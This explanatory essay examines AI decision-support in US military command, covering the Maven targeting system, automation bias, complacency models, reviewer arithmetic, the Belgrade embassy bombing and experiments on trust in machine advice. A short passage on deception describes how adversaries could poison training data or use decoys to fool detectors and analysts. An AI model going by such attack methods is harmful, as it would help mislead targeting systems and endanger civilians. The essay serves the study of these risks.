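# Machine advice in military command: the risks of relying on it, and whether new technology could shock the US military

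## How machine advice reaches a commander

Machine advice in a military headquarters is any target, ranking, assessment or plan that software proposes and that a commander or staff may act on or reject. The software, called an AI decision-support system, produces this advice by analysing data. Armed forces have used computer models to help make decisions for decades, for instance to forecast the weather or estimate a weapon's lethality. Over the past ten years, the uses have widened to include searching imagery for vehicles and buildings, ranking possible targets, matching them with weapons and writing briefs in ordinary English. The US military has used such programs in a large air campaign.

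Commanders may rely on machine advice too much or too little, and either mistake can get people killed. Technology that changes this fast could also shock the US military as a whole if an enemy invents something new, if the military itself moves too hastily, or if it loses a tool it has come to need.

### The commander and the staff

A commander has the authority to order forces to act and is responsible for what they do. Outside the smallest units, no commander can gather the necessary facts alone, so a staff of officers and specialists does it. The staff has sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply, and includes military lawyers who advise on strikes. It keeps the commander informed, works out candidate plans (called "courses of action") and turns the chosen plan into orders.

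*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how much a senior commander has to keep track of, including the numbers, condition, position and supplies of friendly forces, the same facts about an enemy who hides them, and terrain, weather, delays and politics. It compares the modern appetite for software with King Croesus's visit to the oracles before he attacked Persia. The oracle assured him that he would destroy a great empire, and he destroyed his own. The story fits the subject rather well because the advice was correct but Croesus misinterpreted it.

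A general seldom sees machine advice directly. An analyst accepts a detection from the software and nominates a target, a targeting officer accepts the nomination, and the general reads a line on a list or a one-page brief. By then several people have relied on the software, and the general may not know how much their work depended on it.

### One possible target, step by step

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practises it. Soldiers find possible targets, identify them, locate them, filter out those that are not lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then assess the damage.

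Suppose a drone films a long truck beside a warehouse at dusk, and the truck might carry a missile launcher. Software combines the footage with satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals on one map, a process called sensor fusion. A computer-vision program trained on labelled pictures draws a box round the truck and labels it, for example, "launcher". An analyst has to decide whether the label is right. Fusion can help, because an intercepted military radio signal from the same spot would support the label and help to fix the truck's position.

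Next the staff asks whether it may attack the truck. It checks whether the truck is a military object, who lives or works nearby, and whether the warehouse is in a no-strike zone. Software can display such zones, but the display is only as accurate as the list behind it, and people are responsible for the legal judgement. If the staff decides it may attack the truck, the truck joins a queue of targets. Software can rank the queue by value or urgency, which in a busy headquarters largely determines what anyone looks at. Another program proposes an aircraft or a battery for the attack, and a munition for it to use.

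For a larger operation, the staff may also ask a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to draft courses of action. Probasco and colleagues found vendors and officials proposing both this and forecasts of a plan's chance of success. The researchers are much more suspicious of forecasts of human behavior than of, for example, forecasts of where a ballistic missile will land, because no physical law governs what an enemy decides.

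The request to strike then goes up the chain of command on the same software, perhaps with a summary that a language model helped write. Someone approves it and a unit fires. Analysts compare new images with old ones and store their findings in the system. A mistake at this last step can send aircraft back to a wreck or record a working launcher as destroyed. If the mistake is made at the start, the wrong label "launcher" may pass through every later step without anyone going back to the footage.

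### Advice and autonomous weapons

In the truck example, a person formally makes the decision, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Probasco and colleagues don't count physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds of flight or steering a drone swarm, as decision support. The Pentagon's best-known directive in this area, number 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems. Fewer rules have been written about machine advice to staffs.

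Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds the main American targeting platform, relies on the same distinction. According to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which relays a Reuters report, the company answers critics that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. This seems right about who holds the authority, but it leaves open how much deciding the person does. An officer with ten seconds, no access to the footage and a superior waiting may approve whatever is on the screen, which in practice differs little from an autonomous weapon. With more time and a second source, the same officer would have a fair chance of sparing the tanker that the program mislabelled as a launcher. The results of decision support therefore depend on both how good the software is and how well people rely on it.

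### Maven

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, or Maven, the AI-enabled command and targeting system of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War). It grew out of the much narrower Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary Robert Work founded on 26 April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The team's first task was to field computer vision that would detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, and alert analysts to them. The analysts had millions of hours of video and could not keep up. Machine advice at that stage was a box on a video frame, and the Department of Defense described an initial list of 38 classes of objects.

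Google was Maven's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir took over. The current platform grew out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of 18th Airborne Corps exercises. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* dates the first exercise to late 2020. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire against practice targets, while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that took part.

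The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. By that measure, a cell of roughly 20 people matched a famous targeting cell of the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The comparison needs some care because Probasco relied heavily on interviews with people who had built or used the system, the corps earned the result in exercises, and efficiency doesn't measure accuracy. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which would allow a cell of 20 to spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision.

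Palantir's public demonstrations, as Tom's Hardware describes them, show a system that takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite and drone imagery, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. The display marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. A tool called "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes which weapons to send against which target.

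Every US combatant command has the Maven Smart System, and NATO acquired a version in March 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. He linked the rise to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users that spring, which may be an older or narrower count. Many of the newer uses are unrelated to strikes, and ExecutiveGov lists logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it stable funding over several years.

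The US government and military began using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in 2024, and it became part of Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report of October 2026, gives the fullest account of its use there, drawn from former officials, contractors and others who know the system. Analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

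A box drawn on a picture at least directs an analyst to the evidence, but a language model's fluent paragraph may reach a reader who has no picture to look at. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models produce false statements in a confident tone, and give reasons that fit the user's expectations but don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Relying too much, too little, or about right

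*Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst who thinks a truck in the footage is a water tanker may still report it as a launcher because the machine labeled it one. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is reliable enough to follow. For example, a battery commander might ignore a correct warning from a system that locates enemy guns because its previous warning was a false alarm.

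*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the machine's actual accuracy on the task at hand. In one example Probasco reports, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. A model may also do worse because the landscape differs from the one in its training images, and operators do not always notice.

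People make two kinds of mistakes with machine advice. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a crew destroys a water tanker that the machine marked as a target. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a launcher sits under netting, no box appears on the screen, nobody searches that patch of ground, and the launcher fires. Omissions are harder to count afterwards because a missing alert leaves no record.

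A person can follow wrong machine advice without being biased. If a detector's alerts are right 95 times in 100 and the staff has no better evidence, following them is sensible, even though the staff will act wrongly on about five alerts in every 100. To establish automation bias, an investigator has to know how accurate the advice generally was and what else the person could have found out in the time available.

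### Technology shock

A technology shock is a sudden failure or loss that happens when technology outpaces a force's organisation, doctrine or training. It can happen in three ways.

An enemy may adopt the technology first, and Work justified the founding of Project Maven by the need to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Probasco and colleagues cite calls by China's People's Liberation Army for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and an Australian defence study that predicted adversaries who embrace such tools would decide much faster. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a bolder claim by a speaker at a Palantir event, that a system which shortens the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. One should discount what people say at a vendor's event, and calls for software don't show that the software exists or works in battle.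 Still, if the speaker's claim is even partly true, it would also apply to the US military if an enemy had the faster system.

A force may also adopt a system faster than it can expand training and testing. Maven's user base doubled in less than nine months, during a war, and Mazol described commands that wanted to sign up as quickly as they could. Training and testing would have had to expand unusually fast to keep up, although the growth alone does not show that they fell behind.

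A force may also suddenly lose a tool it depends on. In February 2026, one day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said that the change did not disrupt operations (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

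The BBC's sources describe a slower exit, saying the Pentagon was still using Claude in operations against Iran about a week before it announced, on 5 October, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several of these sources are anonymous, but their account deserves weight because Michael and Sankar both have reasons to present the move as painless. Even so, the loss was easy to manage because the Pentagon had months of notice, substitutes available and, it seems, the freedom to miss its own deadline. It would have none of these if a cyberattack or a cut data link caused the loss in the middle of a battle.

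The danger of shock is closely connected to how well analysts rely on machines, because analysts do not choose their working conditions. The organisation decides how many targets one person reviews in a shift, whether training covers the detector's weak spots and whether a colleague checks the result. Probasco and colleagues warn that the promise of speed and smaller staffs can push commanders to "do more with less". Sometimes the pressure is direct. One official told Vincent about an order to the official's own team that nobody may bring in a product without having run it through AI at least once. The order was meant to make people learn, which is reasonable, but it also takes away each subordinate's choice of whether to consult the machine.

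Hurried adoption puts many half-trained people in front of the same software, and a flaw that an experienced analyst would catch can go unnoticed across a whole headquarters. A force can also come to depend on the software. If it shrinks its targeting cells because the software does most of the work, and its staffs stop practising the manual method, 20 people will have to do a job that used to take 2,000 when the software fails.

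## Why good advice can still make decisions worse

Engineers met the problem of fading manual skills in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits decades before armies did. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that operators who watch an automatic process and have to step in when it goes wrong may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

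### Less checking and less practice

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who usually has to watch the machine and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge gives reasons to expect trouble with both tasks.

Watching is hard because so little happens. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because a person can copy down a reading without taking it in.

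Taking over from a machine is hard because skill fades without use. An operator who ran a plant well by hand but has since spent years monitoring it may handle it like a beginner. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on little information. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If headquarters are similar, the loss of skill may not show until the officers who learned targeting before Maven have retired.

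Another of her ironies would remain even if everyone stayed alert and kept their skills up. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check them. The person can't redo the computation and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. An analyst who has to approve a ranking of several hundred possible targets is in much the same position.

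Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, extend the point about lost practice to moral judgment. Both teach at the US Army's staff college. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating over particular cases. On this view, a staff that keeps deferring to software under time pressure may grow worse at judging, even if all the advice was correct. The argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements for it. They also accept that an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

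Psychologists call the decline in checking "complacency", though laziness need not be the cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A watch officer with four screens sensibly looks at the one that needs him, but he may then miss an error on another. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a cyber defence tool that would hide some alerts from overloaded staff, and acknowledges that it could train them to approve its output without checking.

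The effect of workload is less settled than this suggests. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that men left the job to the computer when workloads were light and overrode it much more often when they were heavy. A busy staff might therefore defer too much or interfere too much, perhaps depending on how capable it thinks the computer is.

### A model of the inattentive reviewer

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua derives the decline in checking from incentives alone. In his model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good or bad. He uses a machine's signal to work out the probability that the candidate is good, then either follows the machine or investigates. Investigating always gives the right answer but takes effort worth C, where a right decision is worth 1. He investigates only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range the machine's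 answer is so likely to be right that checking isn't worth the effort.

A more precise machine pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the recruiter investigates less often. Each time he doesn't investigate, he accepts a small chance of error. The table illustrates the model with good and bad candidates equally common and C set to 0.2.

| Machine's error rate if always followed | Error rate of recruiter and machine together |
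|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 0% |
| 35% | 1.4% |
| 18% | 4.3% |
| 3% | 1.2% |
| 0% | 0% |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 35% to 18% triples the number of wrong decisions, though further improvement brings the number down again. The zero in the top row depends on Dell'Acqua's assumption that a recruiter who investigates never errs, which he made to keep the mathematics simple. He says that if recruiters could err, joint accuracy would still dip before rising as the machine improved.

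The recruiter in the model acts rationally when he gives up some accuracy, because the effort he saves is worth more to him. His employer may disagree, since it bears the cost of a bad hire and gains nothing from his saved effort. In a military headquarters, this conflict of interest could be much greater, because the people harmed by a wrong strike are usually far from the analyst who approved it. But most analysts want to avoid killing the wrong people for reasons unrelated to pay, and the model leaves this out unless one gives them a very low C.

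Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. He gave them a perfect machine, a good one, a poorer one or none, and told them which type they had. Recruiters with poorer machines spent more time and effort, and judged the candidates more accurately, than those with better ones. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who improved on poor advice but made their decisions worse when they overrode the perfect machine. This is one experiment, and hiring is very different from targeting, so it shows that the effect can occur in skilled people but not how common it is.

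### The arithmetic of review

A short formula shows when a better machine gives a worse result:

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of recommendations, e is the machine's error rate, and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 50 errors lets 10 through. The developers then cut the error rate to 2%. The reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of the 20 errors in the next 1,000 recommendations, so 14 get through.

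In general, the better machine lets more errors through if the share of errors the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, but the share missed rose from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5. If the reviewer had still caught half the errors, both arrangements would have let 10 errors through.

The formula also shows the limits of this argument. With the original machine and reviewer, 1% of all recommendations were errors that got through. Any machine with an error rate below 1% would do better than that even if nobody checked it. Complacency can therefore cancel out a moderate improvement in the machine, but not a large enough one. It does the most damage where the original reviewer was very good, because a reviewer who caught few errors to begin with can't get much worse.

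There are reasons to expect c to fall as e falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, cites evidence that inspectors disproportionately miss what they are looking for when it is rare, so the last few errors of a very accurate machine may be the hardest to find. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep a supervisor vigilant rises with the machine's accuracy. A regulation can require that a human approve every target, but it can't set c. For this reason, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) warns that a "human in the loop" can give a false sense of security.

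The number of cases, N, matters too, because armed forces buy these systems partly to make more decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that if the number of cases triples while the error rate halves, the number of harmful approvals rises by half, even though each decision is safer. Whether the overall result is worse depends on what the extra decisions achieve. Three times as many correct warnings of incoming missiles might be well worth some extra false ones, but three times as many strikes might not bring victory any closer.

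### Sound advice rejected

A reviewer can also err by throwing out good advice. In Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, over-reliance goes by the name of misuse and its opposite by the name of disuse. The cost of disuse has its own formula:

sound advice lost = N × (1 − e) × r

Here r is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Vigilance tends to raise both r and c, because a suspicious reviewer doubts good advice as well as bad. Suppose the alert reviewer in the example wrongly rejects 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, or 95, while the relaxed reviewer rejects only 2% of 980, or about 20. Counting both kinds of mistake, the alert reviewer with the worse machine makes 105 and the relaxed reviewer with the better machine makes 34.

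A headquarters therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can choose between the two arrangements. With these numbers, they are equally good when approving a wrong recommendation is about 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. A staff choosing buildings to bomb in a city may well set the ratio higher, in which case it should prefer the alert reviewer, even with the worse machine. A crew whose machine warns of incoming rockets would set it far lower, because a needless trip to the shelter does little harm and ignoring a real warning may kill everyone.

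### Errors that the reviewer shares

So far c, the reviewer's chance of catching an error, has been a single number, but it varies from error to error. He can catch an error only if he knows something that the machine does not, or reasons differently from it. If both consult the same database and an entry is wrong, the machine's answer will agree with everything he looks up, and c for that error is zero.

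Suppose that a fifth of the 50 errors in the first example come from a source the reviewer also uses. He misses all 10 of these and a fifth of the other 40, so 18 errors get through instead of 10. A second reviewer of the same ability, who uses the same source but is otherwise independent, would reduce the total to about 12. Adding more reviewers could not bring it below 10 unless one of them used a different source.

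The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how this happens even without AI. In the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. Intelligence officers had its street address but needed coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the building. One officer estimated its position with a land-navigation technique too imprecise for bombing and mistakenly picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

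The CIA then reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location. Staffs at US European Command and the Joint Staff reviewed it too, but they compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that an analyst had entered in a database from the same nomination. Tenet called this "a circular process". The staffs also searched for embassies, hospitals and other sensitive sites nearby, but found none because every database listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

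The intelligence officer who came closest to stopping the strike relied on a different source, his own memory. He heard of the target by chance and remembered seeing, years earlier, that the procurement agency was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the bombing, then left for a training course, unaware that the building was on the strike list. When he returned and raised the matter again, the aircraft was already on its way. Other American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, but nobody consulted them.

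A modern staff could easily repeat this mistake. A program reads a building's category from a database, an analyst checks the category in the same database, and a language model writes a brief that describes the target as confirmed by two sources. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, appears to be a recent example of shared-source error.

Shared software can also spread such errors between headquarters. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that when everyone uses similar models, a force loses the variety of thought it needs to recognise deception and surprise. If two staffs with different habits disagree about a target, someone will at least look again. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites research in which people and machines gained most from working together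 on complex, uncertain tasks where their errors differed. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still be very useful if he makes different mistakes.

### Prediction and judgment

Even a machine that made no factual errors would leave part of the decision undone. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction. They distinguish prediction from judgment, which means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) apply this distinction to armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising what is in a picture as well as forecasting.

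Suppose a detector gives a probability P that a truck is a missile launcher rather than a civilian tanker. Destroying a launcher has a benefit b, destroying a tanker does harm h, and holding fire has a value of zero in either case. Attacking is better only if P × b is greater than (1 − P) × h, which means that P must exceed h ÷ (b + h). If the harm is equal to the benefit, a probability just over 50% is enough. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the staff needs over 90%. If the detector reports 80%, the right decision is to attack in the first case and hold fire in the second, even though the prediction is the same.

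Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as prediction becomes easier, organisations make more predictions and so need more judgment, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. If people can specify the judgment in advance, a machine can act on it many times over; otherwise, someone has to judge each case. They sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
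|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon attacks the wrong target |
| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

They expect most military operations to fall outside the top left corner. Data are poor in war because the enemy hides and lies, reports are missing or misleading, and old data lose their relevance when the mission changes. Judgment is hard because the goals are political. Allies, ministers and generals may disagree about what the war is for, and rules of engagement have to balance military gains against moral limits that sensors can't measure. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that greater reliance on AI will make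 people more important in war.

The distinction is useful, but judgments are sometimes built into software. Someone has to set the confidence level at which a box appears around a truck, and choosing that level means weighing missed launchers against false alarms. If an engineer set it at 70% two years ago, he made part of the judgment then, and the staff may not know. Language models make prediction and judgment even harder to separate, because a draft course of action reflects some view of which losses are acceptable, even if the prompt never mentioned losses. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before staffs had such drafts. Their claim about the growing importance of people now holds up better as advice than as a forecast, because a commander can accept a judgment contained in a draft without noticing.

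### How a ranked list frames the decision

An essay in E-International Relations (2022) describes a decision as the output of a process rather than a single moment when a person says yes or no, so software used in that process shapes the result long before the commander chooses. US Army and Marine planners, for example, list "decision points" before an operation, which are moments when they expect the commander to have to choose. A spreadsheet called a decision support matrix sets out the events that would trigger each choice and the options available. If software suggests the triggers and options, or reports that a trigger has occurred, it determines much of what the commander will decide about.

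A ranked list of targets can make decisions worse by steering what the staff examines. Suppose a program ranks 400 possible targets and the staff has time to examine 50. The other 350 go unexamined without anyone deciding to reject them. Reviewers can catch errors only among the 50, so overlooking a launcher ranked 200th is an error of omission that they won't find, however carefully they check the top of the list. The order also depends on how the program weights different factors. If it ranks by military value and urgency alone, it can place a target beside a hospital above an equally useful one in open country. A lawyer may still remove the target beside the hospital, but by then the staff has spent time on it.

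The list also prompts people to ask which target to attack next, but not whether more attacks would serve the purpose of the campaign. Likewise, a commander offered three courses of action will tend to compare those three and overlook a fourth that nobody drafted, such as waiting.

Experience gives limited protection here, since *How generalizable is good judgment* (2017) cites evidence that the way a choice is presented can sway intelligence professionals. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this more directly by showing participants a model's top two answers to questions the model was unsure about. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The shortlist strongly influenced their answers, but the results don't show that it did harm, because accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where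 the model was right and did not measurably change where it was wrong.

Human staffs have always drawn up lists of options, and a chief of staff can hide an option as completely as software can. But a commander can ask the chief of staff why an option is missing. When software omits one, the reason may lie in model weights that nobody at the headquarters chose, and every headquarters using the system may be missing the same option.

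### New conditions and deception

The error rate e comes from tests, and it holds only while conditions resemble the test conditions. Ringquist and Thompson give the example of a model trained on rural data and then used in a city without retraining.

A drop in accuracy does the most damage when a staff has learned to trust the advice. The relaxed reviewer in the earlier example catches 30% of errors because only 2% of the advice is wrong. If the force moves into a new city and the error rate jumps to 20%, 200 of every 1,000 recommendations will be wrong, and the reviewer will miss 140 of them until somebody notices the problem. Quick feedback might expose it within days in peacetime, but in war the staff may never learn what a destroyed building contained, and may record the error as a success in its own damage assessment.

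Bainbridge saw a version of this in process plants, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Much software that recognises images or writes text fails without an obvious sign, because its answers in an unfamiliar setting have the same format and fluency as before.

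An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to poison the data that systems train on, and to change the problem once a machine gets good at solving it. If detectors find launchers by their shape, the enemy can disguise launchers as buses and put plywood launchers on farm tracks. Because he chooses which errors to cause, he will prefer decoys that fool the analyst as well as the machine, which pushes c towards zero for those errors. A test on ordinary images can't measure this effect, however many images it includes.

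Deceiving the system is hard because the enemy has to guess how it works and make decoys that are convincing in radar and radio signals as well as in photographs. This is harder still when a staff combines several kinds of sensor. Armies also used deception for thousands of years before AI, and human analysts have often mistaken dummy tanks for real ones.

### Comparison with unaided staffs

These arguments describe how machine advice can go wrong, but it should be compared with the work of real staffs, who also make mistakes. People tire, lose concentration, agree with the senior officer in the room and see what they expect to see. The Belgrade bombing, for example, was the work of people following their own procedures. *How generalizable is good judgment* reports that in many fields human predictions are less accurate than simple linear models, which add up a few weighted facts, and that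 expertise doesn't necessarily help.

Whether a machine's advice seems worth using can depend on what it is compared with. In the illustrative arithmetic, 14 errors per 1,000 recommendations looked bad compared with 10. But if a staff without the machine would have made 80 errors in the same 1,000 cases, both arrangements are much better than working unaided, and a commander who refused the machine for fear of complacency would be choosing the worst of the three options.

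Some tasks are safer without human intervention. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18, a fighter that the US Navy launches from aircraft carriers by catapult. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The launch suits automation unusually well because the physics is known, the goal is clear and no enemy interferes with the catapult, which puts it in the top left corner of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table.

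Review can also work as intended. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a set of legal requirements. Unaided reviewers did worse than the software on every requirement, but reviewers who used the software generally did better than either the software or unaided reviewers. They caught most of its wrong recommendations and gained more from the correct advice than they lost by following the wrong advice. However, a reviewer of court papers has advantages that a targeting analyst lacks, mainly that he can read the documents himself and has no enemy trying to mislead him.

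*READY or Not* (2026) cites less favourable evidence from a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, because a commander seldom knows beforehand which will be better, and a team can fall short of it while still doing better than the person would unaided. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that adding a human reviewer always helps.

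Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. According to slides on automation hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. A force that relies on machine advice could make fewer errors in most weeks, until a corrupted database or a new kind of decoy misleads every headquarters at once. Unaided staffs make more mistakes but are less likely to all make the same one at the same time. Because a military has to survive its worst day, preventing simultaneous errors may matter more than lowering the average error rate.

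The unaided staff against whom a system is judged also change over time. Just after the system arrives, they are people who were doing the job by hand a month earlier. Ten years later, they would be people who had never done it by hand, so the software would look better by comparison even if it had not improved.

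## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

To measure how many of a machine's errors people catch, experimenters give them a task and a machine adviser that is sometimes wrong, then count how often they follow the wrong advice. Psychologists began doing this in simulated cockpits, and in 2025 a team did it with future US Army officers. Surveys that ask officers how much they trust AI are easier to run, but they don't measure how many errors the officers would catch.

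### Simulated cockpits

Much of this research goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group the computer, which was very reliable but not perfect. The students who relied on their instruments alone did better, with far higher response rates than those who had the computer.

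Students in a basic simulator have little to lose, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens. They tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis of the data, and careful people may be more inclined to say they feel accountable.

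When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were not there. This makes a bad strike harder to investigate, because an analyst who says he checked the footage and saw a launcher may believe it and still be wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction that other information contradicted. The crew members seem not to have checked independently of each other. In the same study, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unflagged problems.

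### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question with a military task and a much larger group. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

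Ten more pictures followed, with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After each answer, most respondents received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was "an AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its recommendation was right. Some rounds had no recommendation.

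Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or knowingly used it. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

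The rise is better supported than the fall. The model's curve depends on the background score x through the expression 1.289x − 1.547x², which peaks when x is about 0.42. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so most of them are on the rising side of the curve, although the raw switching rates peak near the average score of 0.23. The 16% figure seems to be for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest actual score, the model gives about 19%, which is close to the rate for people who knew nothing.

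Half of the advice was right, so changing one's answer is also not an error in itself. The appendix reports that, among respondents who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI made the changes that mattered for the better about half the time, and those with a lot did so nearly 70% of the time. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling when to follow its advice, which matters more than how often they follow it.

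Respondents who were better at identifying the aircraft, and so had less need of advice, also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

### Cadets and civilians on the same test

The most direct evidence about soldiers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025 the researchers gave the aircraft test to cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

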